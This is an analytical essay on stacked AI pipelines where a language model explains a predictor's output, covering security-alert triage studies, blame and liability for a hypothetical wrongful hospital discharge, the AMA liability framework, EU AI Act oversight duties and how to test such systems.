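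Interviews suggest that many practitioners still want to keep that choice. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers, for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). A majority clearly preferred assistance to automation for triage. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) finds the same preference across earlier studies.

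In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance the highest of the five risks that Thurner and colleagues presented, mainly because it could lead a team to miss attacks. A few participants admitted that they did not always check a language model's output. One manager said that because the tool works well, people skip a review, then skip it again, until the model makes more and more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it". This is Aghion and Tirole's rubber-stamping, and it could turn an assistant into a filter without any change to the software.

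The text can also mislead analysts about the alerts they do see. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together could save effort and were easier to read.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 non-experts judged emails or network traffic, alone and with a language model. They did better with the model but accepted its answers more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not it was right. Each person judged only two or three examples with the model's help, and the models are old, so the study gives only weak evidence of the size of either effect.

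### How often language models dismiss real attacks

Tests on recorded or simulated attacks can measure what a live SOC usually can't, because the researchers know which alerts are real. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. GPT-4.1 could search the surrounding logs before dismissing or escalating each alert. The researchers tried five common ways of organising its work, from a single quick pass to repeated searches and self-review.

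The single quick pass, the best of the five, still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The published figures imply that about 92% of the alerts it dismissed were harmless, so a manager who looked only at those could easily have thought it was doing well.

Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. With one method, GPT-4.1 dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. An analyst could then read an accurate explanation that a search found no related activity, and might take it as evidence that the alert was harmless.

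Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. When GPT-4.1 wrote and answered verification questions, it changed 157 verdicts, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that separates these tasks. One instance of the model investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA can close an alert only with positive evidence that it is harmless or after a sufficiently complete investigation. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), and 99.3% of the alerts it dismissed were harmless. In a second scenario with fewer attacks, it missed 1 of 20.

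These results show that a language model's miss rate depends heavily on the system around it, so a model that does poorly in a simple set-up may do much better in another. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Nearly all the attack alerts in the main test came from scans of a website, and AIDA missed all three alerts from a different kind of scan.

Newer models can also do well on simpler tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 attacks in a set of 100 alerts and mistook four false positives for attacks. In another set, GPT-5 classified 34 of 35 alerts correctly but missed one of the five real attacks. According to Tsegai and colleagues, that benchmark gives the model a selected piece of evidence to examine, so it doesn't have to do the searching that caused so much trouble in their own test.

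One attack can raise several alerts, so missing an alert does not always mean missing the attack. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, therefore counted the attacks left with no open alert. In a simulation of a large company's systems, detectors caught 39 attacks over a day and a half. Gemini 4 cut false positives from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks. A smaller Gemini model closed every alert for 17.

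Canale also found a reason to be careful with playbooks that close alerts when the model is confident. A small model he trained for triage reported a confidence of 0.9 for every alert, because all its training examples contained that number. A rule that closed high-confidence false positives would have closed every alert this model classified as harmless.

### The case for delegation

Without the explanation layer, the ten analysts in the invented SOC could read only 1,000 of the 10,000 alerts. If they picked those at random, they would see about five of the 50 attacks, compared with 48 when the language model picks for them. Leaving an alert unread is also a decision that nobody signs. *CORTEX* cites the breach at the retailer Target as a case where people overlooked critical signals among so many alerts.

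Real analysts would do better than this, since they start with the alerts that detectors rate most severe. But SOCs already use fixed rules to close alerts unread. Microsoft tells customers to switch off a built-in rule that automatically resolves reports of suspicious emails, because the agent does not triage alerts that are already resolved. A language model that examines each email adds scrutiny compared with that rule.

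AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert with GPT-4.1, so 10,000 alerts would cost roughly $1,100. Analysts spending five minutes on each alert would need more than 800 hours.

Speed matters because attackers now need only minutes to spread from the first computer they break into, according to CrowdStrike. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is riskier than acting on a wrong verdict, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to alerts like the one about Lisbon and Singapore.

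The analyst makes a good argument for letting a language model lock accounts, but it does not apply to closing alerts. Someone who is wrongly locked out will complain, so the team will learn of the mistake, whereas nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert until the damage appears. Most interviewees therefore wanted language models to err towards false positives, even though this gives analysts a longer queue.

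Canale's complete pipeline shows that delegation can work under fixed limits. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go to analysts regardless of the language model's verdict, as do certain rare and severe signals. The language model, Gemini 4, can close the rest only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated two-day periods, the detectors caught 127 of 209 attacks. Of those 127, 102 went to analysts automatically and 25 depended on Gemini 4's verdict, so the detectors missed far more attacks than Gemini 4 could have wrongly dismissed. All 25 reached analysts, and false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on Gemini 4's verdict did not reach analysts.

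The limits themselves kept only about four attacks from being missed in the original three periods. Better detection seems to have mattered more, because it linked related accounts and devices and raised alerts on several of them for the same attack. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but another alert about the same attack stayed open each time.

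## Who is responsible when the advice is wrong

Suppose the man with black stools goes home on the pipeline's advice and comes back the next night in shock. At least five parties contributed. One company built the predictor and another trained the language model. The integrator connected the two, wrote the prompt and designed the screen. The hospital, as deployer, bought the pipeline, chose the 10% cut-off and set the doctor's workload. The doctor signed the discharge. (One organisation can fill several of these roles, as when a hospital's own software team is the integrator.)

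The man's family will want to know who is responsible and may get five different answers. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write that organisations routinely use these systems without naming anyone accountable for the output.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

A doctor is morally to blame if she deserves criticism for what she did. She has a duty to answer to anyone entitled to hear her explanation and judge it. She is legally liable if a court can make her pay. Even before anything goes wrong, she has responsibilities that come with her role, such as looking after every patient on her shift.

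Liability, blame and the duty to answer are separate, and a doctor can have one without the others. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake even though no manager did anything wrong. The doctor owes the family an explanation even if she did everything right. Chaturvedi and colleagues call the duty to answer "accountability", and describe liability without it as "punishment without proof". They complain that much of the literature treats accountability as interchangeable with liability or transparency.

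None of the four kinds of responsibility follows from influence alone. An explanation layer can in effect make the decisions for a class of patients, but it cannot deserve criticism, pay damages or answer to a patient's family, so any responsibility for its text has to rest with people and organisations.

### What the doctor could have known

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have known what she was doing or been able to find out.

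The doctor had some control, since she could have admitted the man. But if the hospital gave her two minutes per patient, she had less control than her signature implies.

The doctor's knowledge is harder to judge. Suppose the text recommended discharge and she never opened the score of 12%, so she did not know she was going against the hospital's cut-off. Ignorance excuses her only if it was not her fault. Holly Smith (1983), in *Culpable Ignorance*, calls an earlier failure to find out a "benighting act", and asks whether blame for that act extends to the harm that follows. The doctor's benighting act might have been to stop opening the score, months earlier, because the text had always matched it.

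That habit looks rational under Aghion and Tirole's model, but it is harder to excuse when checking is easy or the doctor has reason to be suspicious. A doctor who overlooks "12%" in large type beside the paragraph has a poor excuse. If the screen shows no score, she could hardly have checked it, so she may be excused for not knowing it. But that does not excuse her for failing to examine the patient in front of her, because every emergency doctor knows that black stools can mean bleeding.

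### The case against the signer

On the simplest view, whoever signs off on a decision is responsible for it. This gives the patient one person to ask, a physician who can examine him, repeat a blood test or reject the software's advice. She accepted the role knowing what it involved, and she would have less reason to check the advice if she could always blame the software. At an AMA panel that Medical Economics covered, one speaker told physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes".

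*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

The main objection is that the person who signs can be blamed for more than they controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator takes the damage to protect the technological system instead of a driver. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the order to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They received much of the blame. A doctor who reads "he can go home" is in a similar position if the sentence does not match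 the score behind it.

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) adds that decision support differs from older medical instruments. An X-ray shows the patient's condition and leaves the reasoning to the doctor, whereas decision support combines the patient's data with medical knowledge to produce a recommendation the doctor could follow without further thought. The paper therefore considers it unreasonable to place all the responsibility on the doctor.

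People can also shift blame onto the AI. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, had people talk through a messaging app, with or without AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have assigned to the other person. Chatting is very different from discharging a patient, but the result suggests that a doctor could also use the AI's text to deflect blame. Elish's warning about misplaced blame does not mean that every operator is innocent.

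### The case against the hospital

The hospital chose the pipeline, the cut-off and the staffing. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys a fast, accurate system and turns its physicians into "controllers" who only review its output. Because reviewing takes less time than a full assessment, the clinic also gives each physician more patients. Most physicians would probably accept whatever the system recommends. If a recommendation is wrong, the physician will have signed it, but the clinic will have created the conditions that made the error likely to be missed.

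A hospital can also audit its logs and find many examples of a problem that one doctor may never see, such as text that contradicts the score in one case out of 500. It can buy insurance and change the workflow for everyone.

But the hospital may not have the prompt, and it did not train either model. If it bore all the costs, the companies that could fix a fault most cheaply would have little reason to do so. A small clinic might also give up a tool that helps more patients than it harms. Holding the hospital responsible works best for what it controls, such as workload, local testing and whether doctors may ignore the tool.

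### Dividing responsibility among the makers

Another approach holds makers responsible in proportion to their control. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that American courts are coming to hold the businesses behind an AI system, from its design and training to its deployment, responsible for its behaviour. The SCHUFA judgment similarly placed a duty on the maker of a credit score, although a lender made the formal decision.

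Each maker can truthfully say that its own part would have been harmless without the others. Thompson (1980) described this "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many officials contribute to a policy, it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming the person at the top, which ignores what everyone else did, and blaming the group, which lets each member escape. He thought individuals were responsible more often than either approach implies, provided they contributed to the result and did not act from excusable ignorance or under compulsion. It is no excuse that someone else would have done the same, so an integrator is still to blame for a reckless prompt even if a competitor would have written the same one.

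If the integrator omitted an obvious check and the hospital ignored complaints about wrong figures, both may be fully to blame, because one party's fault does not reduce the other's. A court must still divide compensation into shares that add up to 100%. The intervention test can help estimate those shares, but it measures how much a contribution changed decisions, and a careful contribution may change as many as a careless one.

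Victims may find it hard to prove any of this. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, says the parties may blame one another and may already have contracts that reallocate liability among them.

Thompson later argued in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that particular people should be responsible for the design of an organisation, and should find and correct the arrangements that lead to failures. In a stacked pipeline, someone would be responsible for the connection between score, text and screen before any patient came to harm. That seems more useful than dividing the blame five ways afterwards.

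### When nobody could have predicted the paragraph

*The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that sometimes no one can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. Traditionally, the maker or operator is responsible because they can predict and control the machine. But a machine that learns may follow rules that its maker did not write and cannot foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

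Language models fit his description better than most technology did in 2004. Nobody at the language-model company chose the sentence about the man with black stools, and the integrator could not have predicted its wording.

People can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite two mathematical results which imply that language models will sometimes produce fluent but false statements. A company that uses a language model to explain risk scores to doctors therefore knows that some explanations will be wrong. It can be to blame for failing to limit the damage, even if it couldn't predict which explanations would be wrong.

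In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) rejects Matthias's conclusion on broader grounds, arguing that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. His argument is more convincing for the duty to answer for harm than for blame. A hospital can name someone to investigate every harmful discharge, and a legislature can make a company pay without proof of fault. But a person who took every reasonable precaution is not to blame. So some harm will be nobody's fault, as in the rest of medicine, though the patient can still receive an explanation and compensation.

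### The integrator's share

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which:

$$B < P \times L$$

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a group of hospitals sees 50,000 emergency patients a year, and one text in 500 reports a risk on the wrong side of the cut-off. That makes 100 wrong texts a year. At 30 seconds each, doctors would need about 417 hours a year to compare every text with its score. The integrator could write a program, perhaps in a week, to make the same comparison for every patient. The check is worth making either way, but the integrator can do it with far less work.

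Earlier AMA principles, printed in Nashville Medical News, use similar reasoning to call for liability rules that encourage action from the party best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm.

The integrator also decides how much information the doctor gets. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, the prompt instructed GPT-4V to justify the classifier's diagnosis and did not allow for doubt. An integrator can instead ask for the evidence on both sides, forbid recommendations, or display the classifier's score in large type. The predictor's maker may not know that its score will be presented within a paragraph, and the language model's provider may not know that its product is being used to advise on bleeding patients.

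There are several reasons to limit the integrator's responsibility. The integrator may be a contractor that built what the hospital ordered, including the recommendation at the end. The provider may update the language model after the integrator has tested it, so the system in use is no longer the one a regulator inspected, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out. An integrator that had to pay for every wrong discharge could protect itself by recommending admission for nearly everyone, or by filling each paragraph with warnings that doctors would soon stop reading.

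The integrator can fairly defend choices the hospital understood and requested, but not faults the hospital had no way to detect. An update is mostly a reason to test again. The danger that liability will lead to defensive text is more serious. It is a reason not to hold the integrator liable just because an outcome was bad, but it doesn't rule out liability for specific failures, such as reporting the wrong number or hiding a score that contradicts the advice.

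The integrator should probably bear the largest share of responsibility for errors introduced after the score is computed and before the result reaches the doctor's screen. That is more than it bears under a licence that leaves everything to the doctor. Its share should be much smaller when the score itself is wrong, and it should bear none when the doctor misses something that only an examination could reveal. If the patient mentions a blood thinner that the pipeline has no record of, the doctor can ask about it more easily than anyone could build software to catch it.

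### Four ways to send the man home

In each of these cases, the man is bleeding, the doctor sends him home, and he comes back in shock.

| What went wrong | Predictor's score | What the doctor read |
|---|---|---|
| The text misstated a sound score | 12% | "His risk is 1.2%. He can go home." |
| The text made a wrong score convincing | 3% | "His risk is 3%. His normal blood pressure fits a minor bleed that has stopped. He can go home." |
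| The doctor overruled sound advice | 12% | "His risk is 12%, above the cut-off. Admit him." |
| The text contradicted a score she could not see | 12% | "He is stable and can go home today." |

The misplaced decimal point is mainly the integrator's fault, because a simple comparison with the log would have caught it. The hospital shares the blame if it never tested the text, and so does the doctor if "12%" was on the screen beside the paragraph. The language model's provider has a weaker connection to the harm, unless it advertised the model as reliable enough to report clinical figures without being checked.

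Responsibility for the wrong score of 3% depends largely on why the predictor was wrong. If its maker had disclosed that it performs badly on patients like these, the hospital should not have relied on it. If the maker concealed this, the maker is to blame. If a member of staff entered the haemoglobin in the wrong unit, the hospital is responsible. The integrator did not cause the error but may have made it harder to doubt. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V's text made wrong diagnoses more damaging for lay readers but not for physicians, so the integrator is less clearly to blame for this when the user is a doctor than when a patient uses the tool at home.

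When the doctor overrules sound advice, the decision is hers and she has to explain it. She is not automatically to blame. If the predictor's probabilities are accurate, about 88 in 100 patients with a score of 12% need no intervention. She may have repeated the blood test, found the result stable and been unlucky, or she may have wanted to free a bed.

The law could discourage doctors from overriding an AI even when they are right to do so. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar advantage. If real juries do the same, a doctor who wants to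 avoid liability has a reason to follow the AI when it recommends the usual treatment, even if her own examination suggests a different one.

The doctor has the best excuse in the last case, because she did not have the score and nothing on the screen suggested a conflict. The integrator let the language model recommend something that the cut-off ruled out, and designed a screen that hid the conflict. The hospital accepted that screen. The predictor's maker did nothing wrong. The family will still go to the doctor first, and she can only tell them what the text recommended. The hospital and whoever wrote the prompt have to give them a proper answer, and the hospital's should include the logged score and the exact paragraph.

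The patient's record may look the same in all four cases, with a discharge and the doctor's name under it.

### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA) issued a framework for clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, says the framework builds on the AMA's recent guidance for organisations in more detail. The AMA says it calls for "clear accountability" that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

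The framework gives physicians, AI developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy the tools distinct responsibilities. In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) reports the association's argument that doctors should not be patients' last protection against faulty AI, because they have little control over how companies build it and hospitals deploy it. This argument is close to Elish's, but the association also has a financial interest in it because its members pay for malpractice insurance.

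An integrator does not fit neatly into these three groups. A company that sells a finished pipeline is presumably a developer. If the hospital's software team writes the prompt, the deploying organisation is doing the same work. A contractor that connects two other companies' models for one hospital could argue that it is neither a developer nor the deploying organisation.

A contract can also shift costs from one of these groups to another through an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a court awards the man $1 million and holds the vendor responsible for 60%, the hospital for 30% and the doctor for 10%. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it pays $900,000 and the vendor pays nothing. The man receives the same amount, but the vendor, which the court considered most responsible, has lost its financial reason to improve the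 product.

Vendors can defend a clause that shifts liability to the hospital by pointing out that the hospital can demand a lower price for taking on the risk and that it controls staffing and training. That could justify a clause limited to harm from the hospital's own misuse. It is a poor justification for one that covers the vendor's faults, especially if the hospital never saw the prompt. The doctor may not have taken part in the negotiation.

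Vendors can also indemnify their customers. An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026) criticises terms that put the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence, and urges vendors to offer "real indemnification", clear performance claims and a defined intended use.

In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI products they used as intended injure patients. Bettelheim and Owens report that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under the proposal, hospitals, insurers and others that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

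The phrase "as intended" could cause problems when one model explains another's output. A vendor that wants to meet the FDA's test of independent review has a reason to tell physicians to review the basis for each recommendation. A doctor who reads only the language model's text would then not be using the tool as intended and could lose the protection, even if the screen and her workload made any other use unrealistic. Legal protection would need to depend on what use the design made practical as well as what the instructions required.

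Hearing Review reports that the association has also adopted a policy that clinical AI tools must explain their output. Under the policy, third parties rather than developers judge whether the explanations are good enough. An independent check would help most if it covered the paragraphs physicians read. A third party that examined only the SHAP values would miss every failure in the table of four cases, except perhaps the wrong score.

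### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties before harm occurs and leaves compensation to other laws. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes.

For a high-risk system, the provider has most of the duties. It must manage risks, test for accuracy, write the technical documentation and instructions, and monitor the system after release. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override it. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

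The provider makes oversight possible, and the deployer assigns people to do it. Assigning them does not ensure that they can detect errors in practice. Giorgetti and colleagues note that the Act gives little detail on how to make oversight effective, and worry that oversight could become a formality that mainly identifies someone to blame.

An integrator that sells a finished high-risk pipeline under its own name is its provider from the start. Under Article 25, a company that begins as a customer or contractor also becomes the provider if it does one of three things:

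1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

A bank that writes a prompt to make a general chatbot assess borrowers would probably meet the third condition. Adding an explanation layer to an approved predictor could meet the second. If the original assessment assumed that loan officers would see a number, replacing that number with a persuasive paragraph may well affect whether they can oversee the system properly. The original provider then has to cooperate with the new one and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

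A contractor may have none of the provider's duties. If a hospital commissions a pipeline and puts it into service under its own name, the hospital is both provider and deployer, even though the contractor wrote the prompt. The Act requires a written agreement in which suppliers of components and services give the provider the information and technical access it needs. The hospital would be wise to insist that this agreement cover the prompt and every later change to it.

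The language model's provider has separate duties if the model is general-purpose. The provider must give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Chaturvedi and colleagues write that the Act's high-risk obligations have applied since 2 August 2026, the original date for uses such as credit scoring. For those uses, this is true only if the postponement that the Commission proposed in November 2025 had not become law by then, so a lender has to check the amended Act for the current date. Medical devices that need an outside assessment originally had a later date, 2 August 2027. The Act lists emergency patient triage separately from medical devices, alongside credit scoring, so a system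 that helps decide which bleeding patients to admit might fall under the earlier date. Most SOC tools are probably not high-risk, because the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure.

The Act exempts some listed uses from the high-risk category if they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, including purely preparatory tasks. An integrator might argue that its language model qualifies because it only prepares a decision. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which rules out most credit pipelines. In other cases, an integrator that claimed the exemption would be asserting that the model's text has little effect on what people decide, and an intervention test could show whether that is true.

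Compensation for injured patients will depend partly on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. A contract cannot limit that liability towards the injured person, though an indemnification clause could still decide which company ultimately pays. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so it could help the man with black stools but not someone who lost a loan because of a misleading paragraph.

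## How to oversee the explanation layer

A doctor oversaw the pipeline in all four versions of the man's discharge. But when the screen did not show the score, she could not see that the text contradicted it, so her oversight did little to protect him.

### Five conditions

Oversight of a stacked pipeline is meaningful only if the person responsible for it:

1. can see the predictor's own output as well as the text;
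2. understands what the predictor and the language model can and cannot do;
3. has time to check;
4. can overrule the advice without paying an unreasonable price for it;
5. works for an organisation that has evidence of how well people use that power.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over it, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. In a commentary that Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. This is a useful test of their ability to intervene, because a doctor who cannot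 manage without the system's advice cannot safely reject it.

Overruling an AI tool can also burden the reviewer more than accepting its output. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The patient may have a needless biopsy if she accepts the flag, but if she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool is right.

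The fifth condition is missing from these lists. A hospital could give its doctors knowledge, time and authority and still not know whether they catch errors. Counting how often they overrule the pipeline would not help much, since a doctor who rejects ten recommendations in a hundred may be right or wrong about all ten. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who reviews decisions, when, with what information and authority, and how they document the review. It warns that a nominal checkpoint can satisfy procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

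### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the section of the EU AI Act on human oversight of high-risk systems, matches some of the five conditions better than others.

| Condition | Article 14 |
|---|---|
| Access to the predictor's output | Overseers must be able to interpret "the high-risk AI system's output" correctly |
| Competence | They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, and stay aware of automation bias |
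| Time | Not mentioned |
| Power to overrule | They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system |
| Evidence of good use | Not mentioned, although overseers must be able to monitor the system itself |

The word "output" could be read too narrowly. If an integrator sells the predictor and the explanation layer as one system, that system's output is arguably the explanatory paragraph, and the score is an intermediate result that the doctor need never see. This reading would defeat the article's purpose, but the wording does not clearly exclude it.

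The article also requires providers to deliver the system in a way that enables people to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives doctors two minutes per patient causes much of their over-reliance itself. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

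None of this applies yet. The postponement that the Commission proposed in 2025 became law on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists individually, which include credit scoring and emergency triage. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. (The statement by Chaturvedi and colleagues that the high-risk obligations already apply is therefore wrong.)

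Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the article unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Adding an explanation layer to an old predictor may well count as a significant change. Until 2028, European hospitals have little else to rely on because, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, the EU's medical device regulation has no specific requirement for human oversight.

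### What physicians miss

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and inserted errors into three of the six for the other.

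Training evidently did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice. Those who received unaltered advice chose the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received flawed advice in some cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the second group was right in only about 62% of the flawed ones.

The trial is weaker evidence of deference than it looks because the comparison group had correct advice. A physician who spotted an error and ignored the bad advice would still have lacked the help that the comparison group got, which could explain some of the gap between the groups. A third group with no advice would have separated this effect from deference.

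Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) included a group without explanations in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Among 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. These students were novices, however, and could be expected to have more trouble than experienced physicians.

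Real errors are also much rarer than one case in two. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 outputs from a system for African primary care and found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of them, or about one in 29. One output claimed that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the clinician's note had not mentioned hydration. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, warns that people monitor systems less carefully when errors are rare, so busy doctors may catch a smaller share of errors than the physicians in the trial did.

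Reviewers catch some errors well. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition.

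A doctor who treated a patient remembers whether she applied a splint, and speech-recognition errors often read like nonsense, but she has no such memory of how a predictor arrived at 12%. *For the record* also notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. Reading the text more carefully may therefore do little to catch filtering.

Several commentaries conclude that hospitals should stop relying on a "clinician in the loop". Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably correct complex AI systems. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) made a similar case earlier in *The limits of clinician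 vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that much of the governance falls to the individual provider in the room.

These papers present arguments and do not measure how often doctors miss errors. The trials support the narrower claim that trained physicians miss plausible errors often enough for a hospital to need other safeguards as well.

### Testing decisions as well as scores

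A hospital that validates only the predictor learns only how often the score is right. To validate the whole pipeline, it would have doctors use the finished screen on past patients whose outcomes it knows, then compare their decisions with those of doctors who saw only the score. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue for system-level accountability, partly because an early error can spread through later steps.

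Testing the whole pipeline would catch an explanation that is faithful but makes bad predictions harder to notice, as in the electricity study by Lukassen and colleagues. But it would not show which component caused the problem, and it would need very many patients to reveal a rare failure.

Swapping texts while the score stays fixed does show which component is at fault, since nothing else differs between the groups. The number of decisions needed in each group depends on how large an effect the tester wants to detect:

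$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the admission rates with the two texts, and 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing admission rates of 40% and 70% takes 40 decisions per group, while distinguishing 40% from 50% takes 384. The formula treats decisions as independent, so a test with few doctors would need more decisions.

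The method covers only the texts someone thought to compare. A hospital also can't give doctors a deliberately slanted text about a real patient, but it could reasonably randomise between a plain restatement and the pipeline's usual text if both were accurate.

The results no longer apply once the integrator edits the prompt or the provider updates the language model. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* assigns validating updates to developers, and local evaluation and monitoring to healthcare organisations. Both groups can keep a fixed set of cases and run each one several times through the old and new versions, because a language model may explain the same case in different words on each run.

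The set has to be large. Someone who reads 100 new texts has only an 18% chance of finding a fault that affects one text in 500. A program that checks 3,000 texts against the log has a chance of over 99%, and if it finds no such fault, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. The program can check figures, signs and cut-offs, as the extraction method does, but it can't predict how doctors will react to a new tone. A major change therefore calls for new tests with people, as does a change in the patients, which a fixed set of old cases would not reveal.

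### Planting errors on purpose

Airports use software to keep screeners alert to weapons, which they almost never see. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how the software inserts recorded images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. Screeners are told whether they noticed, and the airport can measure their performance.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also improve the detection of real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. When the researchers added displays with a planted T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms hardly increased.

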